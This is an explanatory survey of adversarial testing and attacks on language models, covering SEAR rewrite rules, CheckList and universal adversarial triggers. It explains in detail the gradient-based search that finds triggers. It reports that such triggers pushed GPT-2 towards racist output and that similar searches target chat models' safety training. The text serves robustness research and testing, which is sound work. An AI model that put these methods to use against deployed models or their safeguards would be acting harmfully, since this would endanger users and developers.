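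Ribeiro and colleagues trace two of the image model's weaknesses to its training data. Its training questions all began with "what", "where", "when", "who", "why" or "how", so it had never seen one that began with "Which". Zhu, Groth and colleagues (2015), who introduced the dataset in *Visual7W*, did collect "which" questions, but reserved them for a separate task in which the answer is a region of the image rather than words, such as the pillow that is farther away. As for "colour", Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the people who wrote the questions mostly used American spelling.

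These are gaps in the data of the kind that Lakkaraju and colleagues described. In these cases, an automated search for adversaries found weaknesses that ordinary users would also run into, as a British user would with the "colour" problem.

In Ribeiro and colleagues' examples of the film-review rules, changing "movie" to "film" made the prediction positive, and the reverse change made it negative. They don't explain why, but the classifier may have learned that people who write "film" tend to like what they saw. It scores a review by single words and pairs of neighbouring words, so a small association of this kind could decide a close case.

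Ribeiro and colleagues don't report the models' confidence, so we can't tell how many of the flips were close cases. The image model got 44.4% of the unaltered validation questions wrong, with only four answers to choose from. Some of its correct answers were probably little better than guesses, which almost any rewording could have changed. The "colour" rule may therefore expose a real gap in the data and still produce few confident errors.

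Nie (2019), writing on a Stanford reading group's blog, points out that the flip rates don't show how many sentences a rule could have affected. If only 2.2% of the correctly answered questions contained the word "color", the rule would have flipped every one of them. If half contained it, the model would have handled "colour" correctly in more than 95% of cases. The flip rate measures the damage a rule does to a particular dataset, but a user who writes "colour" would want to know the rate among questions with that word.

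A few of the changed answers are not clearly wrong. When "What is the oncorhynchus also called?" became "What's the oncorhynchus also called?", BiDAF's answer changed from "chum salmon" to "keta", which is part of the chum salmon's scientific name, *Oncorhynchus keta*.

### Can people find the same rewrites?

Ribeiro and colleagues compared the program with crowdworkers on 100 correctly predicted image questions and 100 correctly predicted film-review sentences. Three workers saw each one and had ten attempts to change the prediction without changing the meaning. They learned immediately whether an attempt had worked, then chose their successful rewrite that was closest in meaning to the original. The program's entry was its highest-scoring adversary. In a third condition, workers chose the closest of the program's top five adversaries.

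At least ten other workers then rated how close each rewrite was to the original, on a scale from 1 to 5. A rewrite with a median rating of 4 or more counted as equivalent. The table shows how often each approach produced an equivalent rewrite that changed the prediction.

| | Image questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Workers writing their own | 34% | 25% |
| Program's highest-scoring rewrite | 36% | 26% |
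| Workers choosing from the program's top five | 45% | 33% |

The program did about as well as the workers, and the combination did better than either alone. This suggests that the score is good enough to get a suitable rewrite into the top five but often ranks the wrong one first.

In about a third of the comparisons, only the workers or only the program found an adversary. The program made small edits, such as "men" to "males" or "They are" to "They're". Its rewrites differed from the originals by an average of 6.2 characters for image questions and 9.0 for reviews, compared with 18.1 and 43.3 for the workers. One worker changed "Also great directing and photography" to "Photography and directing were on point". Another looked at the picture and expanded "How many suitcases?" to "How many suitcases are sitting on the shelf?" The program missed these rewrites because back-translation tends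 to keep a sentence's structure and does not use the image.

The participants in the study of rules were 26 students, graduates and professors who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or language processing. An interface let them rewrite validation examples, write search-and-replace rules and see at once how many mistakes each rule caused. They had about 15 minutes per task to find up to ten rules that caused as many mistakes as possible without changing the meaning of the text. They then judged 20 SEARs for each task, and the comparison used the first ten that each person accepted.

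| | Image questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions flipped by experts' rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Correct predictions flipped by accepted SEARs | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Both sets together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Average time to write rules | 16.9 minutes | 12.9 minutes |
| Average time to judge SEARs | 10.1 minutes | 5.4 minutes |

The experts' rules added very little to the SEARs. Ribeiro and colleagues think writing such rules is hard because a person has to imagine a rewrite that keeps the meaning and also guess where the model is weak. Part-of-speech tags, which let one rule cover many sentences, were another obstacle. Only half of the experts tried them on image questions, and 36% tried them on reviews.

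The comparison favours the program in some ways. It could search the whole validation set, while the experts had 15 minutes, and the times in the table leave out the program's running time. The program and the experts also both aimed to cause mistakes on the data that Ribeiro and colleagues used to score the rules, so the rules might cause fewer mistakes on new sentences. The drop would probably be larger for the program's rules, since it had tested far more candidates. Still, a gap of more than three to one is large, and the experts had approved the SEARs.

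### Repair by retraining

Ribeiro and colleagues also used the rules that broke the models to produce new training data. They kept the rules that at least 20 of the 26 experts had accepted, four for image questions and 16 for film reviews. They applied these rules to the training data and retrained both models on the original and rewritten examples together.

To test the repair, they applied the same rules to validation examples that the model had predicted correctly. A model without these weaknesses would get all the rewritten examples right.

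| | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Image questions: error on rewritten examples | 12.6% | 1.4% |
| Image questions: error on normal validation data | 44.4% | 45.7% |
| Film reviews: error on rewritten examples | 12.6% | 3.4% |
| Film reviews: error on normal validation data | 22.1% | 21.3% |

Results on normal data changed no more than they would from retraining with a different random seed, so the repair did no clear harm there. But the test applied the same rules used in the repair to new sentences. An image model that has learned to treat "colour" like "color" may still make mistakes on "grey". Jia and Liang's retrained BiDAF looked repaired until they changed the attack slightly, and Ribeiro and colleagues did not try a comparable change.

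### Where the scorer fails

The experts accepted an average of 17.32 of the 20 film-review rules but only 8.69 of the 20 for image questions. All of these rules had passed the filter requiring 90% equivalence, so the scorer let through far too many bad rules for image questions. Ribeiro and colleagues found that it penalises changes of preposition too little and favours common words. One rejected rule changed "on" to "in", and another turned "Where are the water bottles?" into "Where is the water bottles?" They conclude that the method still needs people to vet the rules. The translation models were also inaccurate on long texts, which limits the method to sentences.

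An independent test on another task found more of these errors. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues applied SEARs to six systems that check short claims against Wikipedia. They generated rules from the predictions of the best-performing system and inspected about 100 rewritten claims from each set of rules. They counted a claim as correct if it was grammatical and still had the right label.

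| Source of the rewritten claims | Average error of the six systems | Correct claims | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 handwritten rules | 63.2% | 89.5% | 56.5% |
| No rewriting | 44.8% | 97.0% | 43.5% |
| SEARs from 9,999 claims | 57.8% | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| SEARs from 1,000 claims | 53.9% | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| SEARs from the film-review classifier | 47.4% | 50.0% | 23.7% |

The last column is Thorne and colleagues' measure of an attack's strength. By this measure, all three sets of SEARs were weaker than no attack, because so many of the rewritten claims were faulty. A typical rule replaced "a" with "the", and others deleted words such as "only", which can make a true claim false. The rule (movie → film), however, carried over well from the reviews.

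Thorne and colleagues apparently used the rules without having people vet them, so their result tests the scorer more than the full method. Their handwritten rules also had an advantage because they followed the most common sentence patterns in the training data, and many negated the claim and reversed its label, which a SEAR is not allowed to do. The result still shows that people can write stronger rules than the program when they study the data first, which Ribeiro and colleagues' experts had little time to do.

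Generating rules is also slow for large datasets, because the number of queries to the model grows with the square of the number of examples. Thorne and colleagues needed about a day to generate rules from 1,000 claims and more than two months for the full set of 9,999.

In a related experiment with the same score, they found that some nonsensical sentences with many repeated words scored extremely high. A minimum score cannot remove these, so they discarded the top quarter of rewrites as well as the bottom quarter. Later researchers checked more widely whether automatic rewrites keep the original meaning, and found similar problems with other attacks.

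### From SEARs to CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) made harmless rewrites one part of a broader testing method called CheckList. The method borrows from software engineering the practice of testing a program by checking its outputs without looking at its code. A developer goes through a list of language abilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and writes up to three types of test for each. The failure rates below are for commercial sentiment models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

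| Type of test | Example | Failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance: the prediction should stay the same | Replace "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline | 7.0%, 20.8% and 14.8% |
| Directional expectation: the prediction should move in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one | Add "You are lame." to a tweet, which should not make it more positive | 0.8%, 34.6% and 5.0% |
| Minimum functionality: the model should get a simple case right | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100%, 90.4% and 100% |

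Invariance tests check for oversensitivity, as SEARs do. CheckList's software includes contractions among its ready-made rewrites for these tests. The other two types can also catch overstability, which SEARs cannot. BERT, then a widely used language model, had both problems when judging whether two questions were duplicates. When one question in a duplicate pair changed from "Can I…" to "Do you think I can…", BERT failed to recognise the pair as duplicates in 69% of cases. It also treated questions like "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" as duplicates in 98% of such pairs.

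CheckList's invariance tests for sentiment count a failure only when the prediction changes and its probability changes by more than 0.1, which is stricter than the definition of a SEA. This excludes predictions that flip because of a tiny shift in probability, but the wrong prediction still doesn't have to be confident.

Many of these failures had not shown up on standard test data. BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, were 91.5% and 93.9% accurate on film-review sentences that contained a negation, yet both failed many of the simple negation tests. The team behind Microsoft's model had already tested it extensively and fixed errors that customers reported, but in a session of about five hours with CheckList, they thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many previously unknown bugs.

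CheckList relies on people to think of the tests, which the experts in the SEAR study had found difficult. A trial with 18 participants suggests that a list of abilities to test helps a great deal. Each person had two hours to test how well BERT detected duplicate questions. Those without guidance found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing, compared with 5.5 for those given the list and 6.2 for those also given templates for generating many examples. Most of the gain came from the list, though each group had only six people.

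Later tools used programs again to write some of the tests. In *AdaTest*, by Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), a language model proposes new tests while a person gives feedback. According to the survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), this made users five to ten times more effective at finding bugs. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) extended the tool and shows a person using it to test a sentiment model on sentences about sanitation workers. The model has failed four of six tests by treating their jobs as negative. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (2026), a position paper in favour of test-driven AI development, cites both CheckList and AdaTest.

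CheckList also let researchers test repair more thoroughly than Ribeiro and colleagues had in 2018. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, trained BERT models on CheckList tests and ordinary data. They tested the models on new examples of the same behaviours, on individual behaviours left out of training, and on whole groups of related behaviours left out of training, such as all those involving negation. The scores below combine the share of tests passed with performance on the standard test data, and run from 0 to 100.

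| Task | No training on tests | Same behaviours | Left-out behaviours | Left-out groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 73 | 94 | 91 | 80 |
| Duplicate questions | 75 | 94 | 78 | 73 |
| Reading comprehension | 68 | 91 | 67 | 64 |

Training on tests greatly improved models on the behaviours the tests covered. Much of the improvement carried over to other behaviours for sentiment, but none of it did for reading comprehension, which is BiDAF's task. When the last stage of training left out the ordinary data, one reading model's share of exactly correct answers on the standard data fell from 84.6% to 3.8%.

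The SEAR repair was tested only on the rules used to train it, the equivalent of the "same behaviours" column. The fall from 12.6% to 1.4% on image questions could therefore mean that the model copes better with rewording in general, or only that it has learned four rules.

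## Universal triggers: Wallace and colleagues (2019)

A SEAR affects only the sentences that contain its pattern, so (color → colour) has no effect on a question about size. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for attacks without this limit. Their universal triggers are short strings that push a model towards a chosen output when added to any input. One trigger they found, "zoning tapping fiennes", causes a film-review classifier to label most positive reviews as negative when placed in front of them.

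An attacker needs the model's parameters to find a trigger but not to use one, so one person could find a string and post it for anyone to copy. Wallace and colleagues also wanted universal attacks for a scientific reason. A string that works on thousands of inputs can't depend on the quirks of a single sentence, so it should reveal something the model has learned about the whole dataset.

### How the search works

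Let $f$ be the model, $\mathbf{t}$ an input from the dataset $\mathcal{T}$, and $\tilde y$ the output that the attacker wants. The search looks for the trigger $\mathbf{t}_{adv}$ that achieves

$$\min_{\mathbf{t}_{adv}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{t}\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(\tilde y, f(\mathbf{t}_{adv};\mathbf{t})\right)\right]$$

The semicolon means the trigger goes in front of the input. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model gives the target a high probability. For a classifier, it is minus the logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.14 gives a loss of about 2.0 and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.1. To make the model classify positive reviews as negative, the attacker averages this loss over many positive reviews, with "negative" as the target.

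Testing every word in a 20,000-word vocabulary as a replacement for one trigger word, on a batch of 100 reviews, would take two million runs of the model. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) had introduced a faster way to choose replacements. A network turns each token it reads, whether a word, part of a word or a character, into a list of numbers called an embedding. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each number. The attacker can use the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible replacement at once.

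Ebrahimi and colleagues used HotFlip mainly to swap characters in news articles. In one article, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed a classifier's prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. They also measured how often the attack caused errors above a set confidence level, which few attack papers do. When the attack could change up to 10% of an article's characters, it caused errors above 0.9 confidence on more than 90% of articles.

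Swapping whole words worked much less well. Replacing "good" with "bad" changes the correct label, so Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with similar embeddings and the same part of speech. Under these and a few other restrictions, they could fool the classifier by changing one or two words in only 2% of the film reviews it had labelled correctly.

A trigger leaves the original text in place, so Wallace and colleagues did not need the new words to resemble any old ones. Their search starts from a filler such as "the the the", puts it in front of a batch of inputs and averages the gradient over the batch. For the trigger word at position $i$, with embedding $\mathbf{e}_{adv_i}$, it then ranks every word in the vocabulary by

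$$\left[\mathbf{e}' - \mathbf{e}_{adv_i}\right]^{\top} \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_{adv_i}}\mathcal{L}$$

where $\mathbf{e}'$ is the embedding of the candidate. This multiplies the change in the embedding by the average gradient, and the result estimates how much the loss will change. The lowest values are best.

Here is one step with invented two-dimensional embeddings. The current word is "the", at (0.5, 0.5), and the current loss is 2.0. The batch contains two positive reviews, whose gradients are (1.0, −0.6) and (0.6, −0.2), so the average gradient is (0.8, −0.4).

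| Candidate | Embedding | Change from "the" | Estimated change in loss | Loss when the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zoning | (−1.0, 1.0) | (−1.5, 0.5) | −1.4 | 1.3 |
| tapping | (−0.5, 1.5) | (−1.0, 1.0) | −1.2 | 0.9 |
| garden | (0.0, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.0) | −0.4 | Not run |
| comedy | (1.5, 0.0) | (1.0, −0.5) | +1.0 | Not run |

For "zoning", the estimate is 0.8 × (−1.5) + (−0.4) × 0.5 = −1.4, which puts it first. But the estimate assumes that the loss changes in a straight line, which is only reliable for small moves, and going from one word to another is a big move. The search therefore runs the model on the best few candidates, here two, and finds that "tapping" gives the lower loss.

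A *beam search* keeps the best few strings at each position. With a beam of one, the search would keep only "tapping" and move to the next word of the trigger. With a beam of two, it would also keep the next-best word and try continuations of each. The search repeats this over new batches until the trigger stops improving. For the film reviews, Wallace and colleagues used 20 candidates and a beam of one. A wider beam made little difference against classifiers but helped a great deal against reading-comprehension models. Searches from different starting points ended with similar losses, so a model usually has several triggers that work about equally well.

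### Three words against a film-review classifier

Wallace and colleagues first attacked two sentiment classifiers that read a review word by word. One used word2vec, which gives each word a fixed embedding, and the other used ELMo, which computes a word's embedding from its spelling and context. Since ELMo has no fixed list of word embeddings to search, they attacked that classifier with a made-up word of four characters. They excluded words with obvious sentiment from the word triggers, because otherwise the search could have put "amazing" in front of negative reviews.

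| Classifier | Reviews | Trigger | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | Positive | zoning tapping fiennes | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| word2vec | Negative | comedy comedy blutarsky | 86.6% | 23.6% |
| ELMo | Positive | Four characters | 89.1% | 51.5% |
| ELMo | Negative | Four characters | 90.1% | 52.2% |

Longer triggers did more damage. A single word lowered accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and ten words lowered it to 13%.

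Wallace and colleagues don't explain why these particular words work, but "comedy" probably works because the classifier has learned to treat it as praise. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, counted words in the same set of reviews and found that, after removing very common words, "good", "funny" and "comedy" were the most frequent in positive reviews. A classifier that has learned this association would also tend to misclassify an ordinary review of a bad comedy.

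"Zoning tapping fiennes" is harder to explain in this way. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, calculated that its words have an average frequency of 14, compared with 6,700 for words in normal reviews. The classifier had few examples from which to learn what such rare words imply, and few reviewers will ever use them together. So the two triggers may well exploit different kinds of weakness, although the same search method found both and they do similar damage.

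### "Nobody" and the habits of crowdworkers

Each example in SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, pairs a *premise*, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", with a *hypothesis*. The label is "neutral" if the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. Wallace and colleagues found that putting a single word in front of the hypothesis was enough to make models misclassify examples. They searched for such words using the averaged gradients of two models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention (DA), then tested the words on a third model not used in the search, a version of DA with ELMo embeddings.

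The table gives each model's accuracy. The last column shows how often DA chose its most common wrong label.

| True label | Word added | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo | DA's most common wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | None | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% | Neutral, 8.58% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% | Contradiction, 99.43% |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% | Neutral, 98.40% |
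| Neutral | None | 84.62% | 79.71% | 83.04% | Entailment, 11.68% |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53% | 8.45% | 13.61% | Contradiction, 91.54% |
| Neutral | sleeping | 6.06% | 15.84% | 28.86% | Contradiction, 84.03% |
| Contradiction | None | 86.31% | 84.80% | 85.17% | Neutral, 10.10% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31% | 70.93% | 60.67% | Neutral, 29.04% |

The words worked nearly as well on the third model as on the two used in the search, and on entailment examples the third model's accuracy fell furthest. Jia and Liang's AddAny strings, by contrast, lost most of their effect on a different architecture. The words probably worked on all three models because the models had learned the same thing from the same data.

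Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, had already worked out what that was. To build SNLI, researchers showed crowdworkers a photo caption and asked for one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Workers who wrote many such sentences fell into habits. For a true sentence, they made the caption vaguer, replacing "guitar" with "instrument". For a sentence that might be true, they added a purpose or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". For a false one, they often used a negative word or said that the people in the photo were asleep.

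The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. Their sample answers for the two dogs in the field were that there are animals outdoors (entailment), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (neutral), and that the pets are sitting on a couch (contradiction). "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the best clues to entailment, and a purpose, such as catching a stick, became a clue to the neutral label.

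These habits left dataset artifacts, correlations between words and labels that have nothing to do with the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% of the labels right without seeing a single premise, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. To find the words responsible, they used *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

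$$\mathrm{PMI}(word, class) = \log\frac{p(word, class)}{p(word)\,p(class)}$$

PMI compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would by chance. It is zero if the word carries no information about the label, and positive if the word makes the label more likely. Proebsting and Poliak (2025) analysed part of SNLI in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*. "Nobody" occurs 592 times in that part, and 93% of those hypotheses are contradictions. If each label covers a third of the data, the PMI of "Nobody" with contradiction is log(0.93 ÷ 0.333), or about 1.03.

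This measure can rank rare words too high. A word that occurs ten times, always in contradictions, would have a PMI of 1.10 and rank above "Nobody". Gururangan and colleagues therefore used add-100 smoothing, which adds 100 to the count of each word with each label. This lowers the PMI of "Nobody" to about 0.78 and that of the rare word to about 0.06.

Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI by this smoothed measure and checked where their triggers fell. "Nobody" ranked first for contradiction, "sleeping" was in the 99.99th percentile, and "joyously" was in the 99.78th for neutral. A few triggers, such as "adoptive" in the 27.23rd percentile, did not correlate strongly with their target label.

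They then skipped the search and took words from the top of the list. "No", "tv" and "naked" lowered DA's accuracy on entailment examples to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77% respectively. An attacker who had the dataset but no access to the model could have done almost as much damage as one who had the model's gradients.

The same reliance on clues causes errors even without an attacker. Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test examples into those that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. A DA model scored 92.4% on the first group and 69.4% on the second, while ESIM scored 92.6% and 71.3%. Some of the second group may simply be harder, but a gap of more than 20 points suggests that both models relied heavily on the clues and often failed when the clues were misleading. Of all the triggers, the SNLI words come closest to exposing a weakness that ordinary inputs can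 also expose. This evidence is limited, however, because the test examples came from the same crowdworkers and not from people using the models.

Replacing the crowdworkers with language models did not remove the artifacts. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the original SNLI instructions and had them write new hypotheses. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the new datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, and 92% of its hypotheses containing "swimming" were contradictions. A simple classifier using only ten words got over 60% of the labels right on each of the three datasets.

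### Why triggers rarely produce "entailment"

None of the words in the table made any model more likely to predict entailment. When Wallace and colleagues added each of their five best words to contradictions, the share that DA labelled "entailment" fell from 5.10% to between 0.03% and 2.87%.

They suspect that the models predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. The data gives some support for this heuristic, since Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A fixed trigger can't exploit the heuristic, because the attacker chooses it without knowing which premise it will accompany. The trigger usually adds a word that the premise lacks, which makes entailment look less likely.

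If this is right, almost any unrelated word should damage entailment predictions, and results from Arockiaraj and colleagues fit. They sampled words at random, and the most damaging one, "sisters", lowered their model's accuracy on entailment examples from 91.0% to 0.6%. "Spaghetti", which they picked by hand, lowered it to 19.6%. Correlation with a label therefore only partly explains why triggers destroy entailment predictions so easily. Some of these predictions may also not be errors, since a premise about two women hiking doesn't strictly entail a hypothesis that mentions spaghetti.

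Longer triggers reduce accuracy on contradictions more than single words do. Song and colleagues ran Wallace's search against ESIM with eight words instead of one, and accuracy on contradictions fell from 79.83% to 23.02%. The trigger included "human", "humans", "objects" and "near", vague words of the sort that crowdworkers used for entailment. They don't report which wrong label ESIM chose, so it is unclear whether this is an exception to the rule.

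### Fake answers that fit the question

A trigger against a SQuAD model has to contain the answer the attacker wants, because the model can only answer with words from the passage. Wallace and colleagues fixed a fake answer for each type of question: "to kill american people" for "why", "donald trump" for "who", "january 2014" for "when" and "new york" for "where". They then searched for the words to put around it and placed the whole string in front of the passage. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's answer matched the fake one exactly.

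They used BiDAF to find the triggers and tested them on three other models. QANet has a different architecture, and the other two are BiDAF with ELMo embeddings and BiDAF with an added character-level component. In each cell below, the first figure is the success rate of the fake answer with no words around it, and the second is that of the full trigger.

| Question type | BiDAF (attacked) | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
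|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% → 31.6% | 3.2% → 14.2% | 12.9% → 49.7% | 0.0% → 20.6% |
| Who | 13.8% → 48.3% | 14.5% → 21.9% | 1.0% → 4.2% | 10.4% → 15.4% |
| When | 28.6% → 44.0% | 19.2% → 20.8% | 26.5% → 31.4% | 7.7% → 18.0% |
| Where | 16.9% → 46.7% | 5.4% → 9.4% | 0.6% → 5.9% | 0.2% → 9.4% |

The triggers transfer to other models, but less well than the second figures suggest. On "when" questions, the date alone fools QANet 19.2% of the time, and the words from the search add only 1.6 points. Only the "why" trigger gains more than about ten points from its surrounding words on every model. Searching with two BiDAF models at once often improved transfer. It raised success on the ELMo version from 5.9% to 30.7% for "where" questions, but lowered success on some other combinations.

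The abstract gives a much higher figure, saying that 72% of "why" questions receive the fake answer. That figure comes from a shortened trigger, which succeeded 72.9% of the time on the ELMo version of BiDAF. Wallace and colleagues shortened the trigger by deleting words one at a time and querying the ELMo model to see which deletions helped. On the original BiDAF, every deletion lowered the success rate. The 72.9% therefore measures an attack fitted partly to the ELMo model. The full "why" trigger succeeded 31.6% of the time on the original BiDAF, the model it was made for.

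The fake answer was interchangeable. Changing the "why" answer to "bomb in the classroom" while keeping the surrounding words raised the attack's success rate on BiDAF from 31.6% to 44.5%. The surrounding words seem to mark whatever they enclose as the answer to a certain type of question.

To test this, Wallace and colleagues used an observation from *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018) that models often give the same answer when a question such as "When was the battle?" is shortened to "When?". The team cut every question to its question word and applied the triggers again. On BiDAF, the attack now succeeded 100% of the time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96.0% of the time for "why".

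A bare "Who?" has no identifiable right answer, so these are not errors in the usual sense. But most passages contain several names, and BiDAF picked the one in the trigger every time. When the attack fails on a full question, the question's other words must be protecting the model. This suggests that the model could also answer wrongly in ordinary use, when a question is short or shares few words with the passage and the nearby text contains another name or date of the right type. Wallace and colleagues did not test this case.

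Word correlations explain much less here than they do in SNLI. Wallace and colleagues calculated the PMI between each question type and the four words on either side of the correct answer. "Because" has the highest PMI of the words before answers to "why" questions, and it is in the trigger. But the "who" trigger contains "how", which never occurs just before the answer to a "who" question in the data. When they built triggers at random from the ten words with the highest PMI, the best of twenty attempts did little better than the fake answer alone.

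| Question type | Fake answer alone | Best trigger built from PMI | Trigger from the search | The same words shuffled (average) | The same trigger after the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 1.7% | 37.4% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 34.4% | 27.8% | 13.5% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 39.4% | 21.2% | 13.9% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 42.9% | 34.8% | 31.6% |

All these figures are for BiDAF, and the last three columns use the triggers from the search with two models. The "why" trigger almost stops working when its words are shuffled. The "when" trigger does worse than the date alone if the attacker shuffles it or moves it to the end. So the SQuAD triggers seem to exploit a general weakness, the tendency to choose anything that looks like the right type of answer, but they also depend on details of word order and position that matter mostly for the model under attack.

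### A trigger for generated text

Wallace and colleagues also attacked GPT-2, a 2019 language model that continues the text it is given. A fluent model won't produce one fixed sentence after every input, so they targeted a type of content and searched for a trigger that made a set of racist statements more likely. Thirty handwritten statements were enough for the search, which used the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and returned a meaningless string of six tokens.

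Wallace and colleagues generated 100 continuations of the trigger and labelled them by hand. Of these, 63% contained an explicitly racist statement. The trigger includes a word for a racial group, but that word alone led to explicit racism in only 2% of samples. With a version of the model three times as large, the same trigger produced explicitly racist statements in 58% of samples.

A continuation has no correct answer, so these outputs don't count as confident errors. Readers also can't guess from the string, as they can from "nobody", which pattern in the training data it exploits. Later researchers used similar searches against the safety training of chat models. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found that the resulting triggers transferred inconsistently among 13 open models.

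### Triggers on newer models

Universal triggers still affect larger models. In *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025) lowered the accuracy of language models used as classifiers by appending four to ten tokens to the input. An attacker may not need a dataset. *Finding the Cheat Code*, written by one of the creators of *MINIMAL*, describes how that method finds triggers from the model alone.

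Transfer seems to depend on how similar the models are. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports a search for a harmless suffix that makes a model answer in German. The suffixes worked on 73% to 97% of new prompts when tested on the model used in the search.

| Model used in the search | New prompts, same model | Similar-sized or smaller relative | Larger relative |
|---|---|---|---|
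| Gemma-2-2B | 73.3% | 65% | 5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 80.0% | 95% | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.7% | 95% | Not tested |

The evidence is thin, with 20 prompts for each transfer test and three model families, but it suggests that a trigger found on a small open model won't work reliably against a much larger one.

An attacker can also search for triggers directly on the target model, using only its outputs. In *FlipJev* (October 2026), Liu, Wang and Xiao did this with Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each possible answer to a question about a document, rather than writing text. They selected documents that Jev had judged correctly and confidently, and looked for one suffix per dataset that would turn "yes" into "no". Across nine datasets, the suffixes flipped Jev's answer on 114 of 264 unseen documents (43%), while a neutral note of the same kind flipped none. The suffixes could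 not contain any word that named the subject of the question, so a news story about sport was still about sport and the original answer remained correct.

Some of the resulting errors were fairly confident. On one email, Jev went from 99% for the right answer to 77% for the wrong one. That would count as a confident error at Lakkaraju and colleagues' threshold of 0.65, but not at 0.8. A flip in this study only requires the wrong answer to pass 50%, so the 43% is not a rate of confident errors.

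Because the developer's question defines Jev's task, Liu and colleagues could also test whether a suffix found on one task works on another. One suffix, found using full-length research papers and a question about computer science, flipped Jev's answer on 90% to 100% of the documents in five other datasets, whose questions concerned topics such as sports news and chemical patents. This was by far the best result, and the average over all 72 pairs of datasets was 18%.

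The suffixes were fragile, however. When Liu and colleagues removed or rearranged parts of them, no altered version flipped more than 4% of the documents. Jev's errors depended on particular words in a particular order, whereas many different words, including common ones, caused errors in an SNLI model. An ordinary user is very unlikely to produce such a string by accident. These errors look more like Szegedy and colleagues' rare pockets than Lakkaraju and colleagues' white dogs.

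### Triggers that sound natural

People can easily spot a string like "zoning tapping fiennes", and so can a program that checks for unusual words. Song and colleagues tried to find triggers that read like English, using a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. Their search follows the gradient of the classifier's loss to adjust the numbers rather than the words. It keeps the numbers close to their starting values because the generator produces nonsense if they stray too far. They ran the search from 256 random starts and chose the trigger that best combined damage to the classifier with fluency, which they measured by how well GPT-2 predicted the phrase.

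They compared their triggers with those from Wallace's search, using the same models and the same ban on sentiment words in the film reviews. All the triggers below have eight words.

| Model and true label | Accuracy without trigger | With trigger from Wallace's search | With natural-sounding trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, positive reviews | 89.00% | 15.51% | 26.95% |
| LSTM, negative reviews | 82.57% | 2.85% | 8.55% |
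| ESIM, entailment | 89.76% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ESIM, neutral | 86.52% | 0.00% | 3.26% |
| ESIM, contradiction | 79.83% | 23.02% | 26.78% |

Making the triggers sound natural reduces the damage by between zero and about 11 points, which is little compared with the total. But the phrases are only moderately natural. The one for positive reviews was "the accident forced the empty windows shut down". When Song and colleagues asked people to rate complete texts, 44% of the ratings for texts with their triggers were "natural", compared with 23% for texts with the older triggers and 83% for real text.

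These triggers also transferred in both directions between the LSTM and a BERT classifier, lowering accuracy by 14 to 51 points. Between classifiers trained on two collections of film reviews, transferred triggers lowered accuracy by 18 to 34 points. A phrase that works on both collections can't depend entirely on how one of them was assembled.

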